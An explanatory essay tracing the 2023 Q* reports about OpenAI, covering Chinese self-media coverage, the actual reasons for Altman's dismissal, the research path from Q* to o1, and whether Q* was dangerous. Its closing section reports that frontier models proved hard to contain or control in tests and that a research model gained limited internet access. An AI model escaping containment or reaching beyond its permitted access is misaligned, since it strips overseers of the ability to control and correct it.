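Since June 2017, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have required anyone who provides news to the public online to have a licence. Only news organisations and companies they control can get one for original reporting. This restriction may push self-media towards translation and commentary. But the rules define news as reports and comment on public affairs, such as politics and economics, and on breaking events in society, so it is unclear whether they cover a research project at an American company. A licence would not have helped much with Q*, since the people who knew about the letter were at OpenAI or close to it.

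In July 2023, four months before the Reuters report, the regulator issued a notice on self-media. It requires platforms to make accounts label their sources prominently when they post about current affairs at home or abroad, public policy or events in society. It also bars accounts from taking information out of context and encourages platforms to label disputed information and limit its reach. A strict platform might have labelled claims about the researchers' letter as disputed and limited their reach. The source requirement would have done less to curb exaggeration, which is usually in the headline, because an account can name Reuters at the top of an article and still leave it out of the title.

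Money is a more plausible cause. WeChat lets accounts run advertisements in their articles and pays them a share of the revenue, which rises as more people see or click on the advertisements. An article about a superintelligence "close at hand" will attract more readers than one about a program that can do schoolchildren's sums. No source shows what 日知而智, 21CTO or the Moomoo poster earned, or whether they chose their words to earn more. British and American sites that live on advertising have the same incentive, and IBTimes UK's headline was worse than 日知而智's. The lack of a licence cannot explain the Global Times article either, because the newspaper belongs to the People's Daily group and has its own reporters.

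## Checking the claim against later evidence

The Global Times said that Altman was fired because of Q* and that OpenAI had since renamed it Strawberry. The first claim is almost certainly wrong, at least as the whole story, and the second is probably right. Neither establishes whether Q* was dangerous. But the reason for the firing matters, because the firing made the danger easier to believe. Readers could reason that directors would not dismiss a famous chief executive over grade-school math.

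### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the affair. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published the following March, they traced the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. They ruled out other motives, including concerns about "product safety or security" and "the pace of development".

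That is hard to reconcile with a letter about a frightening discovery. But OpenAI released only a summary, in the same statement that announced the board's full confidence in Altman. The summary doesn't mention Q* or a letter from researchers, so WilmerHale never publicly denied that such a letter existed.

The finding is more convincing because Helen Toner, a director who voted against Altman, gives much the same explanation. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and had sometimes lied to it. The directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT was out. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. By her account, he lied to other directors in October 2023 to get her off the board, after she had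 co-written a paper he disliked. The directors were already talking seriously about firing him by then.

One of Toner's examples concerned safety. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well they worked. Her complaint was still about his honesty, and she never mentioned Q* or a letter. She did say she could not share every example, but she had been heavily criticised over the dismissal, and a warning from frightened researchers would have been an excellent defence.

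In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In extracts that a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that he sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also says that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but first needed a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A letter that arrived shortly before the dismissal cannot have started any of this, though it could have hurried the directors.

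Perhaps Reuters' sources had heard an account of this memo, though it would have to have been badly garbled to become a warning about humanity. Sutskever, a leading researcher, wrote the memo and sent it to directors, and it contributed to Altman's removal. But Reuters described several authors and a discovery that alarmed them, while the memo, as far as the extracts show, was about how Altman managed people. The extracts come closest to Q* in a section on someone called Jakub, presumably Jakub Pachocki, one of the two researchers who, according to The Decoder, had reportedly built Q*. In that section, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run.

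The deposition also casts doubt on Reuters' earliest text, in which Mira Murati told staff that a letter about Q* had prompted the board's actions. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had probably shown her the finished document. She therefore knew of a quite different case against Altman and had supplied much of the evidence for it. In recorded testimony played at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, and quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite".

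Other witnesses agreed with her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's video testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Reuters' account also changed. In its *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever's evidence is about lying. According to 97.9 WEVE, a local radio station, he also told the court that Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI towards any large aim, including safe AGI. So he did care about safety, but he thought bad management was putting it at risk.

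Musk's side had good reason to look for the letter. His first complaint against OpenAI, which he filed in a California state court in February 2024, cited Reuters' report and suggested that Q* might be part of an AGI. If it was, that would have helped him, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. These accounts of the 2026 testimony don't mention Q* or a researchers' letter, though the exhibits may contain more than reporters quoted. The jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the outcome isn't evidence either way because the case centred on OpenAI's charitable mission.

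Two books from 2025 offer broader explanations of Altman's dismissal. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders, blames power struggles. Another summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says that Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting Altman's actions. When lawyers read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's article, he confirmed that he had been waiting for a favourable board but denied expecting the staff to cheer. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives more weight to fears about the technology. As Big Think summarises it, she traces the dismissal to an ideological rift over whether private capital would help or hinder OpenAI in building AGI for everyone's benefit. That rift was years old, however, and did not depend on any one algorithm.

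The letter about Q* may nonetheless exist. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and the public did not know about it in November 2023. But the memo has since become public, and its author and recipients acknowledge it, while no named person appears to have said that they wrote, received or read the letter.

### What Q* was

Early guesses about Q* relied heavily on its name, which is a poor clue. TechCrunch noted that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, had described a mathematical function called Q* in a guest lecture at MIT seven years earlier. OpenAI's published research was more informative. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, spent several days reading it for Understanding AI.

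Lee explains the problem with a puzzle about apples. John gives Susan five apples and then six more. She eats three, gives three to Charlie and the rest to Bob, who eats one and gives Charlie half of what is left. John gives Charlie seven apples, Charlie gives Susan two-thirds of his, and Susan gives Charlie four. How many does Charlie have?

Susan starts with 11. She eats three and gives away three, which leaves five for Bob. Bob eats one and gives Charlie two of the remaining four. Charlie now has five, and John's seven make 12. He gives eight to Susan, keeps four and receives four more, so he ends with eight.

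Each step is easy, but a language model that answers immediately is likely to fail. The sum 5 + 6 = 11 appears thousands of times in its training data, but the whole calculation probably never does. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that models do better when prompted to write out the steps, because they can then use their own output as scratch paper.

OpenAI had meanwhile been working on catching mistakes. It published a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems and had a model write 100 solutions to each problem. A second model, the verifier, rated the solutions, and the system returned the highest-rated one. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times the size without a verifier. In May 2023 OpenAI reported better results, on harder problems, from a verifier that checked every step. The drawback was that the company had to hire people to judge 800,000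 steps.

Some problems also require undoing earlier choices. Lee asked GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests, several of whom could not stand each other, at five tables. It filled three tables sensibly, but the remaining guests could not sit together. None of its choices was a mistake in itself. A person would undo some of them and try again. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind proposed Tree of Thoughts, a method that lets a language model do the same by exploring several branches of reasoning and abandoning the bad ones.

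Lee saw a parallel with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top Go player in 2016. AlphaGo has one network that proposes moves and another that estimates who is winning, much as OpenAI had one model that wrote solutions and another that rated them. He guessed that Q* combined a language model with AlphaGo's kind of search, and ideally learned by trial and error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly guessed that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker program, to work on it.

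Lee also named two obstacles. A model can only teach itself if something other than a person can check its answers, and it would need to learn from its failures while still working on a problem. AlphaGo met the first requirement but not the second, because its networks stayed fixed during a game.

### From Q* to o1

OpenAI has never published a description of Q*. When The Verge asked Altman about it in late November 2023, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that something had leaked. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI was not ready to talk about Q*, but that better reasoning was an important research direction for the company.

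In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. It cited an anonymous source and an internal document. Two other people told Reuters that they had seen demonstrations of Q* answering difficult science and mathematics questions that no model then on sale could answer. If they were right, the project had moved well past grade-school mathematics within months. The Global Times picked up this report.

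On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Brown, a researcher who worked on it, announced it on X with a strawberry emoji, which supports the link between Strawberry and o1. The link between Q* and Strawberry still rests on reporting. It is plausible, since the people and the aim match, but "Q* became o1" probably oversimplifies how the research developed.

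OpenAI did confirm that o1 learned through trial and error to improve its chain of reasoning, detect its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

Lee was right about step-by-step reasoning and trial and error, but he seems to have been wrong about the search. He thought that letting a model backtrack simply by writing more text would not scale well, yet o1 does roughly that, at least as OpenAI describes it. His first obstacle also turned out to be smaller than it looked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train a model to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers, which a computer can check, without anyone marking the steps.

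### Whether Q* was dangerous

The sceptics of 2023 had decent reasons. LeCun and other researchers doubted that Q* was more than an extension of existing work at OpenAI and elsewhere, and TechCrunch concluded that it might be neither monumental nor new. Gary Marcus pointed to the products people could already use. The Information reported that he sarcastically congratulated OpenAI on its breakthrough in response to a screenshot in which Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, gave the answer that Australia does not exist. This was fair criticism of Bing but weak evidence about Q*, because Bing was not running it.

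The dismissals have turned out to be poor forecasts. In 2023 Brown argued that a general version of the search methods in game-playing programs might be a thousand times slower and still be worth the money. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, he asked "What inference cost would we pay" (the price of running a model) for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians and AI systems proved it in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

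Fear inside the laboratories has also grown, and it is better documented than it was in 2023. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

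None of this makes "Q* threatens humanity" true of November 2023. The headline uses the present tense for a system that reportedly did grade-school mathematics. The models that worry people in 2026 can act on computer networks and work for long periods without help, which nobody reported of Q*. They also resulted from three more years of research, much of it at companies that had no part in the project. Later events can't confirm the researchers' warning either, because Reuters' sources never specified the danger.

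But the sceptics' best argument, that Q* extended existing work, did not show that Q* was trivial, since o1 also extended existing work and was not trivial. Marcus had mocked the leap from schoolchildren's arithmetic to taking over the world. AI has not taken over the world, but in three years it has advanced well beyond schoolchildren's arithmetic. Lee's judgement from 2023 needs the least correction. He was certain that Q* was no threat to humanity, doubted that it was the crucial breakthrough for AGI, and thought that it might be an important step towards general reasoning.
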